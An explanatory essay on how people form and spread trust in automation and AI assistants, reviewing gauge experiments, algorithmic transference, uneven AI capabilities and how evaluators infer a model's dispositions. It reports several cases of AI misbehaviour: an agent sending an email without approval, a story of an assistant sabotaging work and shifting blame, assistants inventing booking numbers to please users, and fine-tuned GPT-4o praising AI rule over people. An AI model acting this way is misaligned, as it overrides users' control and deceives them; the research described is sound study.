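AI models do not reliably judge which tasks people find easy. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, researchers asked more than 20 language models to estimate how difficult exam questions were for students. The average rank correlation between the estimates and the actual difficulty was below 0.50, and for GPT-5 it was 0.34. These figures measure only how well the models estimate difficulty for students, and a model that estimates poorly could still have difficulty with the same questions as students.

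A better method is to test the assistant on both easy and hard tasks with known answers. The bilingual colleague could choose twenty simple sentences and twenty difficult ones from old letters that a professional has already translated. If the assistant does much worse on the difficult sentences, a later mistake in a simple one is a reason to worry about the contracts, but if it fails about equally often on both, a mistake in a simple sentence is no more reason to worry than any other mistake.

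## Does a failure in one part lower trust in the rest?

An AI assistant uses the same model to translate simple sentences and contracts, but other machines have several automated parts that work separately. A new car may have adaptive cruise control, a lane-keeping aid and a collision warning. If the cruise control fails, the driver has to decide whether to keep trusting the other two.

People have component-specific trust when they judge each part by its own record, and system-wide trust when they treat all the parts as one unit with one reliability. If the cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also becomes warier of the collision warning. Experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant found component-specific trust, but most later experiments have found system-wide trust.

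### Pumps and gauges

Operators of the simulated plant could reject one automatic controller without rejecting the others. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports a similar result from John Lee and Moray's experiments. When one of the plant's three subsystems failed from time to time, operators' trust in it changed independently of their trust in the other two.

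The research that found the opposite began with a study of aircraft gauges. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability instead of judging each aid separately. In Keller and Rice's 2010 article, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and an unreliable aid again reduced trust in a reliable one.

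With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, so Rice and Geels (2010) used four, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one. They also removed the flying task, and their faulty aid missed problems instead of raising false alarms. Winter, Rice and Reid report in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* that even participants who had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability showed system-wide trust. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable, and recorded how often participants agreed with the aids. Information and feedback improved performance overall, but agreement rates still showed largely system-wide trust.

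In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) raised the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect, but the faulty aid still affected how people used the rest. A journal article by Geels-Blair and colleagues reported the same result that year.

If people averaged the reliability of all the aids, one faulty aid would lower trust in the others less as the number of aids grew. With one 70% reliable aid and one perfect aid, the average is 85%, so people would underrate the perfect aid by 15 percentage points. With one faulty aid among four, they would underrate each perfect aid by 7.5 points, and with one among eight, by less than 4. If one faulty gauge among eight greatly lowered trust in the rest, that would suggest people give it more weight than the others.

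The kind of error also mattered. Tunstall and colleagues measured compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) and reliance in a narrow sense (doing nothing while the aid is quiet). False alarms spread more distrust than misses on both measures, possibly because a false alarm interrupts people and makes them check a gauge that is fine, while they may notice a miss only later.

### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

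Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, used written scenarios to study passengers and drivers. In one experiment, 94 Americans imagined a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and that the pilot said there was no emergency, while the others read about the same flight without the fault. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen, on a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

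The second experiment put 120 people in a rental car. For some of them, the low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. The participants rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

Trust fell in both experiments, and Rice and colleagues report that it fell even for the devices that had not failed. The fault's effect on trust had a partial eta squared of 0.37 in the aircraft experiment and 0.33 in the car experiment. These figures cover all five devices, including the one that failed, so they overstate how much trust fell in the others. The drop varied considerably between devices, so participants did distinguish between them to some extent.

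Winter and colleagues had earlier given the oxygen-mask scenario to 98 Europeans. The overall effect was much smaller than in the American result, with a partial eta squared of 0.09, but trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. That pattern is closer to pure system-wide trust than the American one.

Rice and colleagues also tested what predicted how much trust people lost in the working devices. Negative feelings about automation failures accounted for 21% of the variation for the aircraft and 18% for the car, while age, income, education and fear of flying did not predict the loss. Rice and colleagues suggest that much of this loss of trust may be emotional. But participants reported their feelings after reading about a failure and rating the devices, so the scenario could have influenced both the feelings and the ratings. The analyses also included only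 about 50 people for the aircraft and 60 for the car, too few to rule out a modest effect of age or income.

Distrust of a device can also spread to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people in the United States and India. The fault lowered trust in the other devices and in the airline's staff, a group that included the pilot, flight attendants and chief executive. A statistical analysis suggested that emotion explained at least part of the effect.

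### When a fault is evidence about other parts

Parts that work independently can share a cause of failure. The same mechanics may service a plane's oxygen masks and its autopilot, and an airline that neglects one may neglect the other. So it may be reasonable to presume that a failed component is related to the others, though Winter and colleagues call this "to some extent, illogical."

Suppose nine in ten aircraft are well maintained and one in ten is not. Each device fails on 1 in 10,000 flights if maintenance is good and on 1 in 1,000 if it is bad. Before anything goes wrong, the autopilot has about a 1 in 5,300 chance of failing on this flight. Then the oxygen masks drop by mistake, which is ten times as likely on a badly maintained aircraft. The probability of bad maintenance rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance of an autopilot failure rises to about 1 in 1,700.

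In this example, the passenger has good reason to trust the autopilot less, although it has worked perfectly. But the risk is still small even after tripling, so a passenger who goes from strong trust to distrust has probably overreacted. Trust ratings don't measure the risk people have in mind, so it is hard to tell whether the participants overreacted.

Participants in these scenarios knew nothing else about the autopilot. If they had known that a different company serviced it, or that it had just passed an inspection, the masks would have been much weaker evidence about its condition. Similarly, a company that rents out a car with a broken fuel light may also have neglected the brakes, but a driver who has already tested the brakes has better evidence about them than the light.

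The gauge experiments are stronger evidence that people make a mistake. An aid that researchers confirm is always right stays just as reliable when the aid beside it is faulty, so people who use it less because of the faulty one are rejecting good advice. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean, Rice and Keller in which system-wide trust made people perform worse with every subsystem, whatever its reliability.

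Caution about the whole system can still be the right policy. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all of its subsystems work. Its operator should stop the whole plant when one subsystem becomes unreliable, but can still trust the others.

### Why the experiments disagree

One explanation is that Lee and Moray's participants had more chance to see how each part of the plant performed, because they worked with it over several days. Lopez and colleagues note that experiments lasting more than one session are among the few that have found component-specific trust. In most other experiments, participants spent about an hour or less with an unfamiliar system, and those given written scenarios saw no record of how the parts had performed.

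However, a visible record does not seem to be enough to keep people's trust in each component separate. In an experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw that Lopez and colleagues review, participants received feedback on every component's performance. They trusted the faulty component less than the others, but it still lowered their trust in the reliable ones.

Workload may also contribute. Keeping a separate opinion of each part takes attention, so people who have to fly a drone and watch gauges may form one opinion of the whole system instead. Lopez and colleagues note that many of the experiments that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a secondary task. But Rice and Geels found system-wide trust without a secondary task, so workload is at most part of the explanation.

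Whether distrust spreads probably also depends on what the parts have in common. The aids in the gauge experiments all did the same kind of job, and a participant could reasonably suspect that one program ran them all. A fault in one would then be a reason to doubt the others until they had built up records of their own. This would fit Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread between functions of one component but not between independent components. Parts may not seem independent just because they look different. Kluck and colleagues, whose experiment Lopez and colleagues also describe, gave some participants four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread among them just as it did among four drones that looked alike.

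Another difference is that the gauge experiments relied heavily on behaviour, such as how often people agreed with an aid, while the scenarios used only ratings. Someone who has to double-check one gauge out of eight may check all eight because that is easier than remembering which aid is faulty. They would then agree with the good aids less often, even if they trusted them as much as before. Conversely, a passenger in one of the scenarios may rate the landing gear low and still book the next flight with the same airline.

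### One voice or four

If people need to see parts as separate agents, giving each part its own voice might help. Lopez and colleagues tested this with 82 students who used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. They could adjust each room by hand or leave it to a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, while the rest had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

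All the rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room lights worked only 60% of the time. When they failed, the assistant said it could not adjust them correctly. The students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100, once before the faults began and once at the end.

| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
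|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, but with one voice it changed in every room. Lopez and colleagues conclude that four voices encouraged people to trust or distrust each component separately, while one voice encouraged them to trust or distrust the system as a whole.

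But trust in the three working rooms went up with one voice, whereas in the gauge experiments the faulty aid lowered trust in the good ones. At the end, students with one voice trusted the working rooms about 44 points more than the living room, compared with about 18 points for students with four voices. If component-specific trust means judging each part by its own record, the students with one voice did this better. Their trust was also more accurate, since the working rooms never failed.

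Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these students may simply have been calibrating their trust, which had started near 50 even though everything worked. They still favour the system-wide trust explanation, because opinions of the working rooms changed while the rooms' reliability stayed the same. But the students had also seen up to 48 more trials in those rooms. A group whose lights all kept working would have shown whether trust rises with experience alone.

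Another possible explanation is a contrast effect, in which lights that always work look better next to faulty ones. An assistant that admits its failures in the living room may also be easier to believe when it reports success in the kitchen, whereas with four voices the kitchen assistant had no failures to admit.

The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. Both groups used it less in the living room than elsewhere. In the working rooms, average use rose from about a third of trials to half with one voice and stayed near 35% with four, but the difference could have been due to chance. The task was also easy to do by hand, and mistakes had no consequences. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a separate voice for each part would stop a pilot from ignoring a good aid.

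### From one AI system to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied whether distrust spreads even between AI systems that belong to different governments, in 13 studies with 3,724 people in total. In a typical study, participants read that an algorithm in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 to 7. Other participants read that a person in Arkansas had made the same error, and rated a person in Kentucky.

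The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap was about the same among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a study with 502 participants, people considered algorithms more alike than human employees, and this statistically accounted for the larger spread. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI made no significant difference.

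All of these groups read about a failure before rating an algorithm or a person, so some of the gap could come from an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. But the gap remained in several studies where Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average. In one of these studies, they also told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had very little in common. With this information, the average rating for the second algorithm was 4.64 rather than 5.28, not significantly different from the 4.45 for a person. If the gap came from a general dislike of algorithms, this information should not have reduced it.

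The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. This is weaker evidence about how distrust spreads, because participants may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Longoni and colleagues describe the spread as overgeneralisation, since government agencies use various contractors or build their own systems. But participants didn't know this until the researchers told them. Without further information, it is reasonable to infer more from a program's failure than from a clerk's, because two states can run copies of the same program, which will make the same mistakes, but must employ different clerks. The participants who learned that the algorithms differed seem to have used that information sensibly.

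This spread of distrust may affect whether people use public services. In one of the studies, 201 parents and expectant parents read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated family benefits. Those who read about the algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for such benefits if their own state used an algorithm. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed a survey experiment to test whether seeing one algorithm perform poorly makes people reluctant to use others that do unrelated jobs. They propose that it does so by weakening people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together.

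### Judging all AIs by one

Distrust may spread further after wrongdoing than after incompetence. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked people to read about an office assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its late work. In a comparison story, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and followed procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do good and bad things, such as breaking the law against orders.

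In the first experiment, with about 720 participants, the assistant was either a chatbot or a person. The misconduct raised expectations of bad behaviour from assistants in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Expectations of bad behaviour rose from 2.51 to 3.61 for AIs when Ezal was an AI, but hardly changed for humans when Ezal was human (4.05 and 4.15). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are, though they did not test this explanation.

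Participants may also have known much more about humans than about AIs. Most adults have met thousands of people and only a few AI systems, so, as in the Beta-binomial model, one bad AI should change their opinion more than one bad human. Participants' opinion of AIs fell further but had started higher, and even after reading about the misconduct, they expected less bad behaviour from AIs than from humans.

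These ratings measure moral expectations rather than trust, and no participant had to rely on an assistant afterwards. They also concern an assistant that did harm on purpose. A user who hears that another company's chatbot misread a date has less reason to suspect all chatbots of bad intentions.

One person's failure also lowers trust in others, at least in those with the same role. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes research by Annabelle Roberts in which customers carried distrust from one service provider to the next. For example, a traveller who finds a holiday rental dirty is more likely to distrust the next owner. Similarly, in the first experiment by Manoli and colleagues, one bad human assistant damaged the reputation of human assistants.

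The two owners probably have only their line of business in common, but two AI products with different names may run on the same model. Suppose a travel company's chatbot invents a booking number. Someone who uses another company's assistant for translation should take this seriously if both products use the same model, but much less seriously if they don't. Users often can't tell which products share a model, so they may lose trust in an unrelated assistant or keep trusting one with the same fault.

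## Do people learn where a general-purpose AI system is strong?

A general-purpose assistant has one name, but its success rate varies widely across tasks. A driver can see that the cruise control and the collision warning are separate devices, but someone who asks an assistant to translate a letter and then read a chart gets both answers in the same fluent prose, and has to learn from experience which task it does better.

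In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) treats this as an information problem. Users may know a system's average quality, but they need to know its reliability on the task at hand. Gans compares what a system knows to the pylons of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but the walker would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

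In Gans's model, users' requests fall evenly along the bridge. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since developers have good reason to train AI models most on what people ask for most. But even if average performance is better as a result, users cannot tell from the average where the remaining gaps are.

### One assistant, three success rates

Biswas and colleagues tested whether people learn that an AI system is better at some tasks than others. In their study, 240 American adults worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

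Each task had ten trials, making 7,200 in total. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one. Afterwards they estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time. They also gave an estimate before the first trial of each task.

Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. In a simpler statistical analysis, the difference was about 4 points. By the first figure, someone who finished the picture questions expecting the assistant to get 85% right instead of 55% would typically start the grammar task with an estimate about 9 points higher, although the assistant got seven in ten of the grammar questions wrong.

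Part of this link may come from the participants' tendencies. Starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust, and trusting people probably gave higher estimates at the end of a task too. But the order of the tasks was random, and when the researchers left participants' earlier estimates out of the analysis, the assistant's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate. So experience with one task seems to have changed expectations of the next.

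Within a task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the Beta-binomial model. The researchers had measured how firmly each person held their starting opinion by asking in advance what they would expect after one correct answer and after one wrong one.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that participants left their estimate unchanged after 67% of the answers. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the model prescribes. The 95% figure overstates how closely they followed the model overall, because it excludes every answer they did not respond to. However, people can leave an estimate unchanged even when they have taken the evidence into account. Suppose someone gives their starting opinion the weight of ten answers, and after seeing five real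 ones they expect a success rate of 60%. Another success should raise this by only 2.5 percentage points, and they may not bother to move the slider.

Participants who changed their estimate at least once started an average of about 30 points away from the assistant's actual success rate and finished each task about 21 points away. In the Beta-binomial model, a user whose starting opinion carries as much weight as ten answers would halve the gap to about 15 points after ten trials. Participants who never changed their estimate were still almost 30 points off at the end. Most people therefore learned something about where the assistant was strong, but their estimates were still far off after ten answers with immediate feedback.

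Participants' beliefs also affected whether they used the assistant. They were more likely to let it answer when they thought it more accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves, even at the same estimate of its accuracy. They used it less for grammar, where it was worst, than for the other two tasks. This is consistent with the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend, but the researchers gave each task only one success rate, so the difference could also come from the tasks themselves. Many participants may have felt that they needed less help with English sentences than with planning a trip.

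### Should users start afresh with each task?

Biswas and colleagues expect rational users to reset completely, which is right in the two-level model only if success rates at different tasks are unrelated.

The assistant's success rates on the three tasks were related in this experiment. Suppose a participant had known that the rates were 30%, 60% and 90%, but not which task had which. After ten trials at 90%, the remaining rates would be 30% and 60%, so the participant should expect 45% from the next task. After a task at 30%, they should expect 75%. For every 10 points better the assistant did on the first task, they should expect 5 points less on the next. Real participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the rates, and could only draw on their experience of other technology.

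Among real AI models, performance on one kind of task is often a good guide to performance on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions. Models that scored higher on mathematical and symbolic tasks also tended to score higher on reading pictures, with a correlation of about 0.87. The correlation was still about 0.7 among the nine best models, although nine is too few for a precise figure.

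A carry-over of 3 points in 10 is therefore not obviously too much. It is lower than the two thirds or more that analyses of benchmarks would support, and close to the 0.36 in the earlier example of translation and booking. Participants' estimates had moved only about half as far as the evidence justified, so the share of the justified change that carried over to the next task was even smaller. Their slow learning within each task seems a clearer mistake, because a starting estimate that is too high does little harm if people correct it after the next few answers.

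The correlation between tasks means that a model that is better than its rivals at sums is probably also better than them at reading pictures. But reading pictures may still be harder than sums for all of them, and someone who uses one assistant for only one job cannot learn whether it is from the assistant's record, however long that record is.

### From arithmetic to calculus

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) had already proposed a way to study how people fill this gap. Their "human generalization function" describes how likely a person thinks an AI model is to answer one question correctly, after seeing its answer to another. They argue that developers should judge a general-purpose model by its performance on the questions people choose to give it, which depends on both this function and the model's abilities.

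The paper's main example compares two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. After trying model A, the user realises that it can only do arithmetic, gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 correct answers. After seeing model B succeed at multivariable calculus, the user assumes that it can also do the easier kind, gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers.

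Model B can do everything model A can and more, but its success rate in use is 67%, compared with 100% for model A. Model B also gave 100 more correct answers, so switching to it leaves the user worse off only if the harm from a wrong answer outweighs the benefit of a right one. A user who knew about model B's gap in the middle would have got 200 correct answers and no mistakes.

To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey respondents how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed respondents how it had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers did not change respondents' estimates, so they trained a small language model to find pairs that were more likely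 to do so. They collected 18,972 judgments in all. According to their final predictive model, a wrong answer changes people's estimates for 46% of random pairs, and a right answer for 32%.

People in this survey carried over less than those who worked with the simulated assistant. But they saw only one answer at a time, often on a remote subject, while people working with the assistant saw ten answers in each task. Changes too small to report after one answer could add up over ten.

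The researchers then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, the most capable. For a user who asks a model any question they think it will more likely than not get right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 matched them worst, scoring 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, and that people may get worse results from them than from smaller ones when mistakes have serious consequences.

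This evidence is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score counts a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as a right one, so it almost entirely measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The researchers also scale the score by the total weight of a model's answers, so GPT-4 gained almost nothing from making fewer mistakes. The result therefore shows that people were about as bad at telling which questions GPT-4 would get wrong as they were for a much weaker model, but not that GPT-4's users would have suffered more harm. The study also used a language model trained on the survey to predict people's beliefs, and nobody in the study chose which questions to give GPT-4.

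The individual failures are more persuasive. The model Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed a question with almost the same wording. Respondents who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes later work by Mancoridis and colleagues on a similar problem, "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that people who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model may define metaphor correctly but be poor at spotting metaphors in a text.

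### Does a longer list of functions earn more trust?

People also see what an assistant advertises. A long menu of services, such as translation, travel and tax advice, might lead them to think the assistant is generally competent before it has done anything.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested a modest version of this idea with 270 American Reddit users. Participants read a discussion of a news story about vaccines, with an AI assistant's panel beside it. Some saw only a summary in the panel, while others also saw topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

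Participants who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more things, but neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably changed how they rated its intelligence, ability, integrity or benevolence. The extra functions slightly raised ratings of intelligence, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A larger study might find a small effect.

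Participants who thought the assistant was more versatile also tended to think it was more intelligent, and those who thought it was more intelligent trusted it more. These ratings came from the same questionnaire, so a good general impression of the assistant could have raised all of them. The questions about ability were also only about its help with that one Reddit post. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a longer list of functions makes people trust an assistant with all of them, but participants were not asked to trust it with another task.

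Experience may matter more than cues from the system. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed first-time users of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. These users formed their ideas of what an agent could do mostly from how their requests turned out, and much less from anything the system showed them in advance.

### Trusting an agent to send an email

If people judge an agent by its results, they might trust it most with the tasks it does best. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

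| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students calibrated their trust to each task. The email stands out, but trust differed by only 0.15 points across the other four tasks, which ranged from searching a folder to judging job offers. The ratings would look much the same if students had a single opinion of the agent and strongly objected to one thing it did.

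All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One student objected even after telling it to send the message once it was written. The researchers call this "delegation regret", a user's regret that an agent acted without authorisation, even if it did the job well. They suspect that students wanted control because the email reached another person and could not be taken back. The assignment check had higher stakes, but a student could look at the chosen file before submitting it. But the email also had the lowest success rating, so part of the lost trust may reflect a poorer message.

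The students saw each task only once, so they could not learn the agent's success rates. Their ratings show which actions they would leave to the agent, and this can differ from how well they expect it to perform. A manager may expect an assistant to write 95 good emails out of 100 and still want to read every one before it goes out. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that beliefs about competence may carry over between tasks while the wish for control depends on the task, which would reconcile their results with those from the simulated assistant.

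*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 934 people in which those who used generative AI for more purposes trusted it more overall. The survey cannot show whether good experiences across many tasks raised their trust or whether people who already trusted it tried more tasks.

### How uneven are current systems?

Learning where an assistant is strong matters partly because current models are not good at everything. Kelly and colleagues show that the best models answer nearly all simple questions correctly, but that their remaining mistakes are hard to predict.

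Their test has 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and those in each group require the same skill but differ in their details. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several models had failed, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at simple things. It is more useful for showing where they fail.

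The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, or sixteen answers in a row, an estimated 86% of the time.

Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right for only 70% of the groups. It actually did so for 92%, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Users can in principle learn to avoid such questions. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time.

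Even repeated failures are hard to learn from. Among the 12 best models, most groups of questions with any failure had only one version that caused trouble, and a model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the others. An assistant that miscounts the keys on a ring would probably count the keys in a similar picture correctly, so a user who sees the mistake may wrongly conclude that it can't count objects. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. The difficulty seems to depend on details that people would not think important.

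People could also learn broader patterns, such as a weakness at reading pictures. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, but the size of this weakness depends on the model. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen answered consistently for 93% of the mathematical and symbolic groups but only 48% of the picture groups, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 98% and 90%. Someone who switched from one to the other would have to learn the pattern again.

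Human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI, would mislead users here. People who tried the candidate questions did best on pictures (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%), while the reverse was true of the models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, although the researchers had picked the questions to make models fail, which may have strengthened the contrast.

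How hard people find a problem can be a better guide to how well AI will do within one kind of task than across different kinds. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that require finding the best explanation for something. Problems that more people solved tended to be solved by more models, with a correlation of 0.67. A user might reasonably expect an assistant to struggle more with puzzles of this kind that people find harder, but not assume that it can read a picture well just because people find that easy.

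A model's settings can also change where it is strong. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its consistency fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 70% to 67% on pictures. If a company lowers this setting, a user who learned that the assistant is excellent at mathematics may still rely on it for that when it no longer is.

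Asking the assistant where it is weak may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its chances of solving programming tasks, though newer Claude models seemed less overconfident than older ones. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models did express doubt on 39% of the questions they failed, and OpenAI's on 7%. But the researchers did not check how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so it is unclear whether a user should treat such doubt as a warning.

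Users can still detect a large difference in accuracy between kinds of task by checking answers. Averaged over the 18 models, single-try accuracy on the first question in each group was 98% for mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% for pictures. Someone who checked 20 answers of each kind would typically find at most one mistake in the first set and three or four in the second. But as models improve, users have fewer mistakes from which to learn where the next one is likely to be. With a model that is right 98% of the time, a user would have to check about 500 answers to collect ten mistakes and look for a pattern in them.

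## Can tests show what an AI model is disposed to do?

A user may have to check hundreds of answers to learn where a good assistant goes wrong. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups can run that many tests in a day. They can also test situations that users rarely meet, and sometimes examine the model's internal workings. But like users, they have to use what a model has done to infer how it will behave in situations they haven't tried.

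Evaluators often test a model's alignment, the degree to which its behaviour fits the aims and limits that people intended for it. Suppose an evaluator gives an assistant 300 opportunities to invent a booking number, and it never does. The assistant may be honest, but something else may have produced the good behaviour.

### Masks and mimics

David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) rejects the view, once held by many philosophers, that a disposition is a fact about what a thing would do. In Lewis's precise statement of the view, something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. If this were true, a test would reveal a disposition directly. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* lists counterexamples by Martin, Smith, Johnston and Bird that many philosophers consider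 decisive.

In some of these cases, a thing has a disposition that doesn't show, like the fragile glass in thick packing. Mark Johnston discussed such cases in 1992 and, according to *Unfinkable dispositions*, called them "masking". In Alexander Bird's 1998 version, a poison is still deadly even if someone who swallows it takes the antidote in time.

A thing can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks, which philosophers call mimicking. Suppose a cleaner waters an office plant every evening without the staff knowing. The staff forget to water it for a month and it thrives, so they decide that it tolerates drought. Lewis's example is a foam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone who hates foam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up in pieces if struck, but it isn't fragile in the way a glass is.

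If a company's filter removes the booking numbers an AI assistant invents before anyone sees them, it masks the assistant's tendency to invent them. If every website in a test displays a booking number, the assistant only has to copy it, so it will look honest even if it would invent one when a page fails to load. An evaluator can uncover these problems by removing the filter or changing the websites.

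A model's dispositions are harder to judge when the interference comes from the model itself. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird consider a similar problem about people who follow a rule, such as addition, but sometimes make mistakes. Some philosophers say these people are disposed to follow the rule, but other tendencies mask this disposition. Handfield and Bird reply that at least some of these tendencies are lasting and belong to the person, so the person has no straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

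By the same reasoning, an assistant that invents booking numbers because it tends to please its users is disposed to report accurately when the truth is welcome. It does not have a broader honest disposition hidden by its tendency to please. Other philosophers think a thing's own properties can mask its dispositions, but the narrower description is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the assistant, because it helps them predict when the assistant will invent a number.

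### From one bad habit to many

A bad result on one test may be evidence about a model's other habits. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that bad habits can be connected. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as harmful advice or praise for the idea of AI ruling over people. The original model gave no such answers.

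The rate of misaligned answers was lower on a broader set of questions, and most answers to the original eight were acceptable. But a later version of the paper, in *Nature*, reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases, depending on the model.

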